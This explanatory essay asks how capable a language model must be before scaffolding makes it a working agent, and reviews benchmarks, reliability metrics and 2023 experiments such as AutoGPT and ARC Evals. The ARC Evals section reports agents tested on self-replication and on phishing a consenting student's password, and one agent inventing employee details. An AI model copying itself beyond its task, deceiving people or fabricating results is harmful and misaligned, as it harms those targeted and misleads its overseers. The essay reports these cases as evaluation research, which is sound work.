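# How capable a language model must be before a scaffold can make it a working agent

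## What a scaffolded agent is and when it counts as working

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict how a passage continues. An AI agent built on such a model can also search a folder, edit a file or run a program, then use the result to carry on until the job is done. It does this through ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model a goal, carries out the actions the model writes down, and feeds the results back for another round. Engineers have put scaffolds around models of very different sizes, from the largest commercial systems to ones that run on a laptop.

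How capable a language model must be before any scaffold can make it a working agent is an open question. The answer matters for law because some proposals for governing AI would limit the computation a developer may use to train a model. Such a limit would also restrict agents if weak models can't work as agents with any scaffold, but it would restrict them much less if a good scaffold can make up for a weak model.

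### The model, the scaffold and the loop

The base model is the trained language model inside an agent, without the software around it. Elsewhere, the term often means a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, but an agent's base model has usually had plenty of that training. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. At each step, the model can use only information that is in this window or in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

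A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as "read file" and the file's location. The model cannot open the file itself, so the scaffold recognises the call, opens the file and adds its contents to the context window. If the model gets the tool's name wrong or leaves out an argument, the scaffold can only return an error message. This cycle of output, execution and new input is the observe-act loop, which runs until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or tokens.

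An invented run on a real bug illustrates the loop. Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break because it checked them with a search pattern that used `$`. In Python, `$` matches both at the end of a text and just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end.

1. The scaffold gives the model the bug report, the instruction to fix the fault, and a list of three tools: read a file, edit a file, run code.
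2. The model outputs a call to read `validators.py`. The scaffold adds the file to the context. It contains two validators, one for ASCII usernames and one for Unicode usernames, with the same faulty pattern.
3. The model outputs an edit that replaces `$` with `\Z` in the ASCII validator. The scaffold changes the file.
4. The model outputs a small test program that offers each validator a name with a line break at the end. The scaffold runs it. The ASCII validator rejects the name and the Unicode validator still accepts it.
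5. The model outputs the same edit for the Unicode validator and runs the program again. Both validators reject the name.
6. The model outputs a message that the work is complete, and the scaffold stops the loop.

The agent made a mistake during the run and then fixed it. A chatbot that gave a single answer after step 3 would have fixed only half the bug.

Writers differ on which part of this to call the agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word for the model and scaffold together, so testing an agent means testing both. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), uses it for the model and the prompting that turns its output into actions. The survey calls everything else the scaffold: the control loop, the isolated environment where tools run, memory storage, retry logic, and the management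 of any sub-agents. Anthropic's usage better suits the question of how capable a model must be, because a model can be observed completing a multi-step task only with some software around it. A working agent is therefore a model and scaffold that together complete multi-step tasks of a stated length, at a stated success rate, without human help.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish three properties that are easily confused. Long context is a property of the model, a long horizon (many sequential decisions) of the task, and long-term memory of the system as a whole. A model with a short context window can still work through a long task if the scaffold summarises or discards earlier material, though this risks losing a detail that turns out to matter.

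### The competence floor and limits on training compute

The competence floor is the level of base-model ability below which no scaffold can produce a working agent for a given kind of task. A model that fails with five scaffolds may still be above the floor, because a sixth might succeed. The floor also depends on the task, since a model too weak to repair software may still manage simple file-sorting. The floor matters for compute caps, which are legal bans on training runs above a stated size, because a cap limits only the base model, not the scaffold, the number of attempts or the running time. A cap therefore prevents working agents only if it keeps models below the floor for the tasks its drafters are worried about.

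Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates it as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects the error. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) applies this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens give roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only the active ones. The label 35B-A3B, for example, means 35 billion parameters in total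 and 3 billion active.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ FLOP. It imposes duties such as technical documentation but does not ban the model. One draft treaty would set a ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of the Llama figure.

Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the ability of most existing language models fairly well, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in size and data. But he objects that it misses agents whose ability comes largely from computation at the time of use, such as searching through many possible plans. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. His objection is strongest if extra running time can turn any weak model into a capable agent, because a training cap would then do little. If running time helps only models that are already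 fairly good, a low cap keeps much of its effect.

### Running alone is a design choice

Running without supervision is a poor test of whether an agent works, because the amount of supervision is a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice and preferences, then an approver. At the highest, the user is an observer while the agent plans and acts alone. A developer can build all five versions from one model and one set of tools.

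Autonomy on this account is separate from capability. A weak agent with a simple, narrow job can have much more autonomy than a strong agent that must ask before every action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent with access only to a calculator has low agency, but it can still be highly autonomous if it runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching.

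*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, also treats independence from the user and performance on tests as separate. It repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This can be true only of agents with broad tasks, because the unattended calculator is already fully autonomous in its small domain. Anyone can remove the human from the loop, however weak the model, so running unattended is not evidence that an agent gets anything done or that its model meets the competence floor.

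### Four tests, from lenient to strict

Whether a model is above the capability floor depends on what "working" means, and the word has at least four sensible meanings. AgentFloor, a benchmark for small models, similarly arranges its tasks in levels of increasing difficulty.

| Test | What the system must do | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at all | Make valid tool calls and leave a result | Share of valid calls; state of the environment at the end |
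| Short tasks | Finish brief tasks at a stated rate | Success rate; time horizon of minutes |
| Long tasks | Keep to the goal over many steps and repair its own errors | Time horizon of hours; success after errors |
| Repeatability | Succeed on the same task every time | pass^k |

#### Acting at all

Old models can fail even the most lenient test when run with modern software. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, re-measured only 14 of 33 models when it changed its testing software. One reason was that some of the others, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold, although METR had produced figures for all three in its earlier round. A model can fail to act because it lacks ability or because its format doesn't match the software's, and changing the software can sometimes fix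 the mismatch.

A model's claim that it succeeded does not count as a result. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Finding a reservation is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent may have made valid calls and still booked the wrong flight.

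#### Short tasks and the time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the tasks. METR's time horizon is meant to provide one by expressing difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, defines the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

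METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for any task length *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half at *t* = *h*, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). With β equal to 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of thirty minutes.

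Two parameters thus fix the whole curve, so a model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task. This can happen when the model gets better at hard tasks where it seldom succeeds, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve (METR, 2026). The estimates can also be imprecise. In the same note, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

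The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish a task several times faster than that human. The human is also new to the problem, more like a freelance contractor than someone who has worked on the code for years. Horizons can be quite different outside software, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. A 50% horizon of several hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over all work of that length, because some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

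#### Long tasks and recovery from errors

METR counts a task as long only if it is coherent work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is the standard example of a long task, because each repair uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The survey by Chen and colleagues measures a task's horizon by the number of sequential decisions. The two measures can give very different results. A mechanical procedure with a vast number of identical moves is extremely long by the number of decisions, even though each move may need hardly any thought.

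On long tasks, agents can fail in ways that short tasks don't reveal. Chen and colleagues list losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job complete, and drifting from the goal. No current model avoids errors entirely, so agents need to recover from them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

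Recovering from an error usually requires a signal from outside the model. In the Django run, the signal came from the test program, which showed that one validator still accepted the bad name. The survey cites evidence that models asked to check their own reasoning without such a signal do not reliably improve it. It also reports that the scaffold often limits an agent, but leaves open how much of the ability to sustain long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. METR provides modest evidence that the model matters more. It ran five models on the same tasks under two different software set-ups. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under one and 6.0 under the other, while Opus 4.5's was 289 and 270. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two models. But both set-ups were competent, and the comparison cannot rule out that a very different scaffold would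 do more for a weak model.

#### Repeatability and pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task in a set. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row on one task is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁸, which is above 99.9%. How good the agent looks therefore depends on whether the user needs every attempt to succeed or only one.

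Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the stricter measure, with a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers of a shop or an airline. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

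Real agents succeed more often on some tasks than on others, so averaging across tasks matters. In the retail part of the benchmark, Yao and colleagues measured a success rate for GPT-4o of about 61% on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. The rate for all eight would have been near 2% if every task had a 61% chance of success. GPT-4o must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done poorly on others. An agent that always solved seven tasks in ten and always failed the other three would score 70% on both measures.

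METR describes the same clustering for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance on each attempt at a mixed task, pass^8 for the whole group is about 33%, compared with 0.4% for an agent with a 50% chance on every task. Pass@8 is about 67% and barely rises with more attempts, because eight attempts are enough to solve nearly all the mixed tasks and retries don't help with the tasks the agent always fails.

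In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that even repeated success is only part of what users need. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields to divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs reach the same outcome by similar paths and at similar cost. Robustness is how well the agent copes with faulty tools, altered data formats and rephrased instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 checked tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period. Overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench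 and almost none on GAIA, although the agents' confidence became better calibrated and they followed rules more reliably.

Their consistency score does not establish a competence floor. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16, and one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from capability, and they find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. A test of whether an agent works must measure consistency and success together, as pass^k does.

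The robustness results also bear on recovery. The experimenters made tool calls fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and most models coped well, though many still did worse when the wording of the instructions changed. A failed tool call normally returns an error message, whereas a wrong decision made twenty steps earlier does not, so coping with injected faults is weaker evidence of recovery than it first appears. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a later review, adopts the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. It also recommends measuring the whole run instead of only the end.

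An agent should face a stricter test if it will work without human oversight. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent fails one task in ten, and nobody can tell in advance which one, it may still be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Nobody can yet measure horizons at the reliability that the more demanding uses require. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length, with far less than 1% of them faulty. Claims about the minimum model capability needed for highly reliable agents therefore rest on extrapolation.

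### Hard floors and practical floors

A weak model may fail because it is below a hard floor of capability, where no amount of extra running helps, or because it is below a practical floor, where extra running would help but costs too much.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, but not for a rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. At *q* = 0.1, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of success. At *q* = 0.001, it takes about 3,000. Whether that is too many depends on the price of an attempt and the value of the result, so a practical floor falls whenever computing gets cheaper. At *q* = 0, the probability of success is zero for every *k*, regardless of price.

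Repetition also requires a verifier, which is a test, program or model that judges whether an attempt is correct. Without one, the user has 3,000 candidate answers and no way to identify the correct one. Existing tests can often serve as the verifier for software, but a market analysis has no comparable check. For that reason alone, the minimum model capability needed in practice may be higher for the analysis.

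The two kinds of floor are harder to tell apart by experiment than to define. If an agent fails all six runs, the number METR uses, its true success rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred straight failures, the rate could still be about 3%, which would give at least an even chance of one success in thirty-odd attempts. Anthropic warns that with the strongest models, zero successes across many attempts usually indicate a broken task. With a weak model, the cause could also be a hard floor or a low success rate that a longer experiment would have revealed.

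A persuasive case for a hard floor must therefore explain the failures as well as count them. For example, the model may never produce a valid tool call, or the information the task requires may not fit in its context window. Even these explanations hold only for the scaffolds already tried. Software can force output into a valid format and summarise material that is too long, and either step may turn an apparently hard floor into a practical one.

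### SWE-bench Verified and its faults

Much of the evidence on working agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Its problems come from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change to the code. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. Because many of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

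In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. It had audited the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share, such as a function name that the issue never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not describe, and the remaining 5.1% had other defects. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model found difficult. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If all of those were impossible without inside knowledge and the rest were sound, a solver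 without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had reached by then.

The audit also found that, with the right prompts, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of problems or their official solutions from memory. Given little more than the Django username bug's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash returned the text of the issue and the exact fix, including `\Z`. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for flawed tasks too.

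Bad tests lower a score, while memorized answers raise it, and nobody knows the net effect for a given model. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that an agent would fix 40% of the bugs in a company's private code, and a gap of a few points between two models may reflect their training data. These two faults are less likely to account for a large gap or a score well above zero. A model that has to work through a scaffold must still find the file, make a valid edit and leave the rest of the program intact, even if it remembers the fix. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that an agent can act and finish tasks than of the exact rate at which it does so.

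## AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023

In the spring of 2023, two open-source programs made the observe-act loop widely known. The developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT on 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI on 2 April. In both, the user supplied only a goal, and a language model wrote a task list and worked through it. Both struggled with anything beyond short jobs. Over the following months, researchers tested similar loops and showed how much of the trouble came from the model and how much from the software around it.

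### How the loops worked

BabyAGI was the simpler program. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, Nakajima modeled BabyAGI on his own working day, when he starts with the first task on his list, adds others as they come up, and reorders the list at night. His published version followed the same routine using GPT-4 and 105 lines of code.

AutoGPT added tools that let it search the web, read and write files, run code, and start further agents to handle subtasks. After reading its code, Dan Chen described it in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* as little more than a layer of prompts on a repeating loop with memory. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) shows one step from a run meant to build a to-do-list website with Vue, a web framework. Together the two accounts give the following loop.

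1. The user states a goal, here the to-do-list website.
2. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the goal, the list of available commands, and as much of the earlier history as fits in the context window.
3. The model replies in a fixed format with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work, and one command. In Xiao's example, the plan was to check for a new version of Vue, install it if there was one, and then build the site. The criticism was "None". The command was a web search for the latest version.
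4. The user approves the command, approves several steps in advance, or types feedback.
5. The scaffold runs the command and stores the result in memory. A database lets it find old entries that resemble the current situation.
6. The scaffold builds the next prompt from the goal, the updated history and any entries it has retrieved, and the cycle repeats.

In the version Chen read, a second call to the model also reviewed each proposed action and explained why it was good or bad. The model therefore wrote the task list, did the tasks and judged the work. Unless the user stepped in, nothing independent of the model checked whether a task was finished.

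### How they failed

The most common complaint was repetition. Xiao relays reports from users whose copies of AutoGPT were still looping after a whole night. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told Fast Company Middle East that agents could not recognise that they had already done a step. One likely cause is that once an earlier step no longer fits in the context window, the prompt contains no record of it unless the scaffold retrieves it from the database. Another is that a failed step changes the prompt very little, and a model set to produce the same output for the same input will tend to choose the same command again.

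Agents also drifted from the goal. Omar built one to research the market for waterproof shoes, and it started researching shoelaces instead. This kind of loop is prone to drift because the model rewrites its plan after each result, so a side topic in one search can become the next task.

While planning a child's birthday party, one agent Chen describes tried to open `daughter_preferences.txt`, a file nobody had created. Chen also describes agents that tried to read a Twitter post, received an error saying they lacked permission, and did not work out that logging in might help.

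Some runs ended too early, with the job done wrongly. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) measured a similar failure in WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million real Amazon products. The agent has to buy an item that matches a description in every respect, including options and price. Using GPT-3.5, an AutoGPT-style agent made a purchase in 86% of 50 trials but bought the right item in 12%. With GPT-4, it made a purchase in 68% of trials and bought the right item in 24%. About 65% of GPT-4's purchases were wrong, compared with 86% of GPT-3.5's.

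Every step cost money because it required a call to the model. At the time, GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. Xiao assumes that each step fills the 8,000-token window and that 80% of it is prompt. That gives 6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06, or about 29 cents a step, and $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. The estimate is somewhat high, since early steps have little history to include. AutoGPT also could not save a successful series of steps for reuse, so a user who had paid to find a Christmas recipe would have to pay again to find a Thanksgiving one.

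### AutoGPT's scores on GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AutoGPT on a fixed set of questions, which gives a failure rate that anecdotes cannot. One author worked at AutoGPT. The benchmark has 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, each with one short correct answer. A typical easy question asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions may need any number of tools and steps.

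| System, November 2023 | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| AutoGPT running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |

Judging by the reported percentages, AutoGPT answered about 22 of the 466 questions correctly, and GPT-4 alone about 20. The loop therefore added almost nothing overall, although it took 40 times as long on the easiest questions. At Level 2, AutoGPT got one question right. At Level 1, it scored higher than GPT-4 alone by a margin small enough to be chance, although Mialon and colleagues call its results disappointing by comparison even at that level.

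"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" suggests that the prompt and settings AutoGPT used with GPT-4 may have been at fault for its low score. GPT-4's results with plugins support the view that the scaffold kept the model from using some of its ability. When a person chose the tools for each question, GPT-4 answered about 68 questions correctly, three times as many as AutoGPT. However, that setup was not an autonomous agent, and it still failed every Level 3 question. A better scaffold could have raised AutoGPT's score considerably, but still left it far below the human score. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy on GAIA has since risen a great deal with newer models.

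### The ARC Evals tests

ARC Evals, now called METR, built four agents and gave them more practical tasks. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examines how close such agents were to being able to keep themselves running without human help, by earning money, copying themselves to new computers and adapting to obstacles. Three of the agents used GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest scaffold let the model write down its reasoning and run commands on a computer. The others also let it browse the web and delegate subtasks to new copies of itself.

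The four agents each attempted 12 tasks once and succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, with individual totals ranging from one task to four. All four found a password on a computer's file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's ten most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

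In the longest run the paper describes, the agent took more than a hundred actions trying to obtain a Harvard student's password with a fake email, with the student's consent. When it delegated the background research, it didn't mention that the target was at Harvard, so the research covered a different person with the same name, and the agent based its email on that research. It then made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and finally got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site. The early mistake spoiled later steps that the agent might otherwise have carried out well, which is one way errors compound over a long task.

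The failures resembled those that AutoGPT's users had reported. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Another agent, asked to find a company's new employees, invented their names and email addresses. Agents also misdiagnosed errors, for example deciding that a password was invalid when the fault was in their own code. Human overseers occasionally overrode a model's refusal to do something unethical or worked around a bug in the browsing tool, but otherwise did not help.

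Kinniment and colleagues warn that these results don't set an upper limit on what GPT-4 could do, since better scaffolds or further training might produce more capable agents. In their experience, the quality of the scaffold made a significant difference. The tests are good evidence that a moderate effort with 2023 methods did not produce a working agent for tasks of this kind, but they don't establish that GPT-4 was too weak for any scaffold to make it a working agent.

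### The strongest public model failed too

Many of the loops that failed in 2023 ran on GPT-4, the strongest model then available to the public, not on small models as people sometimes say. AutoGPT could also use GPT-3.5, so some of the anecdotes may concern that weaker model, but the GAIA results and three of the four ARC Evals agents used GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute well above the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, yet with the scaffolds of the time it could not do these jobs reliably. Newer models do far better in equally simple loops, which suggests that the models' limited ability was a large part of the problem.

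### Keeping the scaffold and changing the model

Holding the scaffold fixed and replacing the model separates the two causes more directly. Yang and colleagues did this with the AutoGPT loop on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a countertop.

| Base model in the AutoGPT loop, June 2023 | WebShop success (50 tasks) | ALFWorld success (134 games) |
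|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 made only six more purchases than GPT-3.5 on WebShop, but on ALFWorld it completed 65 games to GPT-3.5's 10. Yang and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-3.5 struggled to infer steps that the instructions left out, such as how to heat a mug, and they expect that more worked examples in the prompt would have helped. Vicuna, an open model built on Meta's LLaMA, could not act on WebShop because it could not write its replies in the required format.

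The experiment also shows that the minimum capability needed depends heavily on the task. Much smaller models, trained specifically to imitate successful play, scored 22.7% on WebShop and 30.6% on ALFWorld, well above Claude and GPT-3.5. These models had the advantage of more steps per task, and they could not have done other tasks.

*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate scaffold for an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools from them. Voyager uses GPT-4 to propose tasks of suitable difficulty, write a short program for each one, and check whether the program worked. It stores successful programs in a library for later use. The full GPT-4 version found 5.7 times as many kinds of item as a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and the rest of the system was unchanged. The gap might have been wider if GPT-3.5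 had replaced GPT-4 everywhere.

Wang and colleagues also compared scaffolds while keeping GPT-4 as the model. They rebuilt AutoGPT for Minecraft and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts, while Voyager succeeded in all 12. When AutoGPT could use Voyager's library of programs, it succeeded in 4. A good scaffold made a large difference to GPT-4, at least in a game where it could control the character through ready-made commands. But these comparisons do not show whether the same scaffold would help a weaker model as much.

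Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tested that interaction with a scaffold that rewrites itself. The starting point is a short program called an improver. Given another program *s*, a scoring function *u* and a language model *L*, the improver *I* asks the model for several better versions of *s*, scores them, and returns the best, written *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*). The improver's own score is the average quality of what it returns over a set *D* of tasks:

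score(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Since the improver is also a program with a score, it can be run on its own code. The new version then performs the next round. The language model stays the same throughout.

The test task used strings of ten binary digits. A program had to learn, from examples that included some wrong labels, to predict whether a hidden selection of the digits contained an odd or even number of ones. With GPT-4, the average score across five runs rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other tasks, and on one set of logic problems it raised the score from 21% to 75%.

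With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% to 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5's ideas for improvement were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some edits did little harm to the short test programs but broke the longer code of the improver, which then had to carry out the next round. A later version of the paper added Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model. Its score also fell, but more slowly, because most of its changes were small and harmless.

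This is the clearest evidence from 2023 that the benefit of a scaffold can depend on the model inside it. It doesn't establish a strict minimum capability, because GPT-3.5 succeeded in a few runs, and someone with enough money could repeat the process and keep only the successful runs. Zelikman and colleagues accept that stronger scaffolds and a larger budget might overcome some of a weak model's limits.

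### Why self-criticism needs a sound critic

AutoGPT's designers hoped that a model could catch its own mistakes if the scaffold asked it to look for them. A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose the model chooses the right action with probability *p*. A critic then rejects wrong actions with probability *d* and right actions with probability *f*, and after each rejection the model tries once more with the same chance of success. The probability of ending with the right action changes by

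*p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *f*)

If an agent chooses the right action 50% of the time, a critic that rejects 80% of wrong actions and 20% of right ones raises its success rate to 65%. A critic that rejects both equally often adds computation without improving the success rate. If it rejects right actions more often than wrong ones, the success rate falls.

When the critic is the same model, *d* may be low because the false belief that led to a wrong action can also make that action look correct on review. For example, an agent that has wrongly concluded its password is invalid has no reason to criticise a plan to replace it. This helps explain why unaided self-checking is unreliable.

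Voyager's critic was more useful because it had information from outside the model. It was a second call to GPT-4 that used facts from the game, such as what the character was carrying, to judge whether the task was complete. Removing it cut the number of items found by 73%. It still made mistakes, and once failed to count spider string as evidence that the character had killed a spider. A good critic was not enough by itself. Reflexion, an earlier scaffold built around self-criticism, used the same critic in these tests but never made even a wooden tool, partly because nothing broke its vague goal of exploration into manageable tasks.

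Outside advice can also harm an agent's performance. On WebShop, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a suggestion at each step from the small model trained for the task, and its success rate rose from 12% to 20%. With random suggestions, it fell to 6%. On ALFWorld, suggestions from a trained model lowered GPT-3.5's success rate from 7.5% to 3.0% but raised GPT-4's from 48.5% to 51.5%. The results come from a small number of games, but they fit the idea that a model must be able to recognise bad advice to benefit from advice that is only sometimes good.

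STOP used a scoring function outside the model instead of having the model judge its own work. An early version of the function reported accuracies above 1,000% when programs returned their answers in an unexpected format. After this error was corrected, GPT-3.5's results still got worse on average. An outside scoring function can help select the best of a model's candidates, but it can't produce an improvement if the model hasn't written one.

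## The same simple loop with later models

The 2023 experiments tested no model later than GPT-4. The closest thing to a controlled comparison of later models uses mini-SWE-agent, a short program that does little more than connect a language model to a command line. Its developers, who also maintain SWE-bench, run many models in it on the same 500 bug-fixing problems, so differences in score come mostly from the models.

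### A loop of about a hundred lines

The SWE-bench (2025) team published the central code and the prompts in a post about GPT-5. A run goes as follows.

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, some instructions and an example of the required format.
2. The model replies with its reasoning and exactly one shell command. If the reply contains no command, or more than one, the scaffold returns an error message and the model tries again.
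3. The scaffold runs the command in a fresh shell and adds the output to the conversation. It cuts the middle out of anything longer than 10,000 characters and stops any command that takes more than 60 seconds.
4. The cycle repeats until the model runs a command that prints an agreed completion line, or until the run reaches 250 steps or $3.

The scaffold keeps the whole conversation in the prompt and has no task list, critic, sub-agent or memory database, which makes it simpler than AutoGPT. The loop takes about 100 lines of code, though Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000.

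The model gets some help from its instructions, which recommend reading the relevant files, writing a script that reproduces the fault, editing the code and running the script again. They also include sample commands for editing files. A command line helps too, because it returns exact error messages, which AutoGPT's web searches did not. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can work as an agent in a favourable setting, but it doesn't show that AutoGPT would now succeed at market research.

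### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Base model | Release | Scaffold | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | SWE-agent | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | SWE-agent | 23.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.0% |
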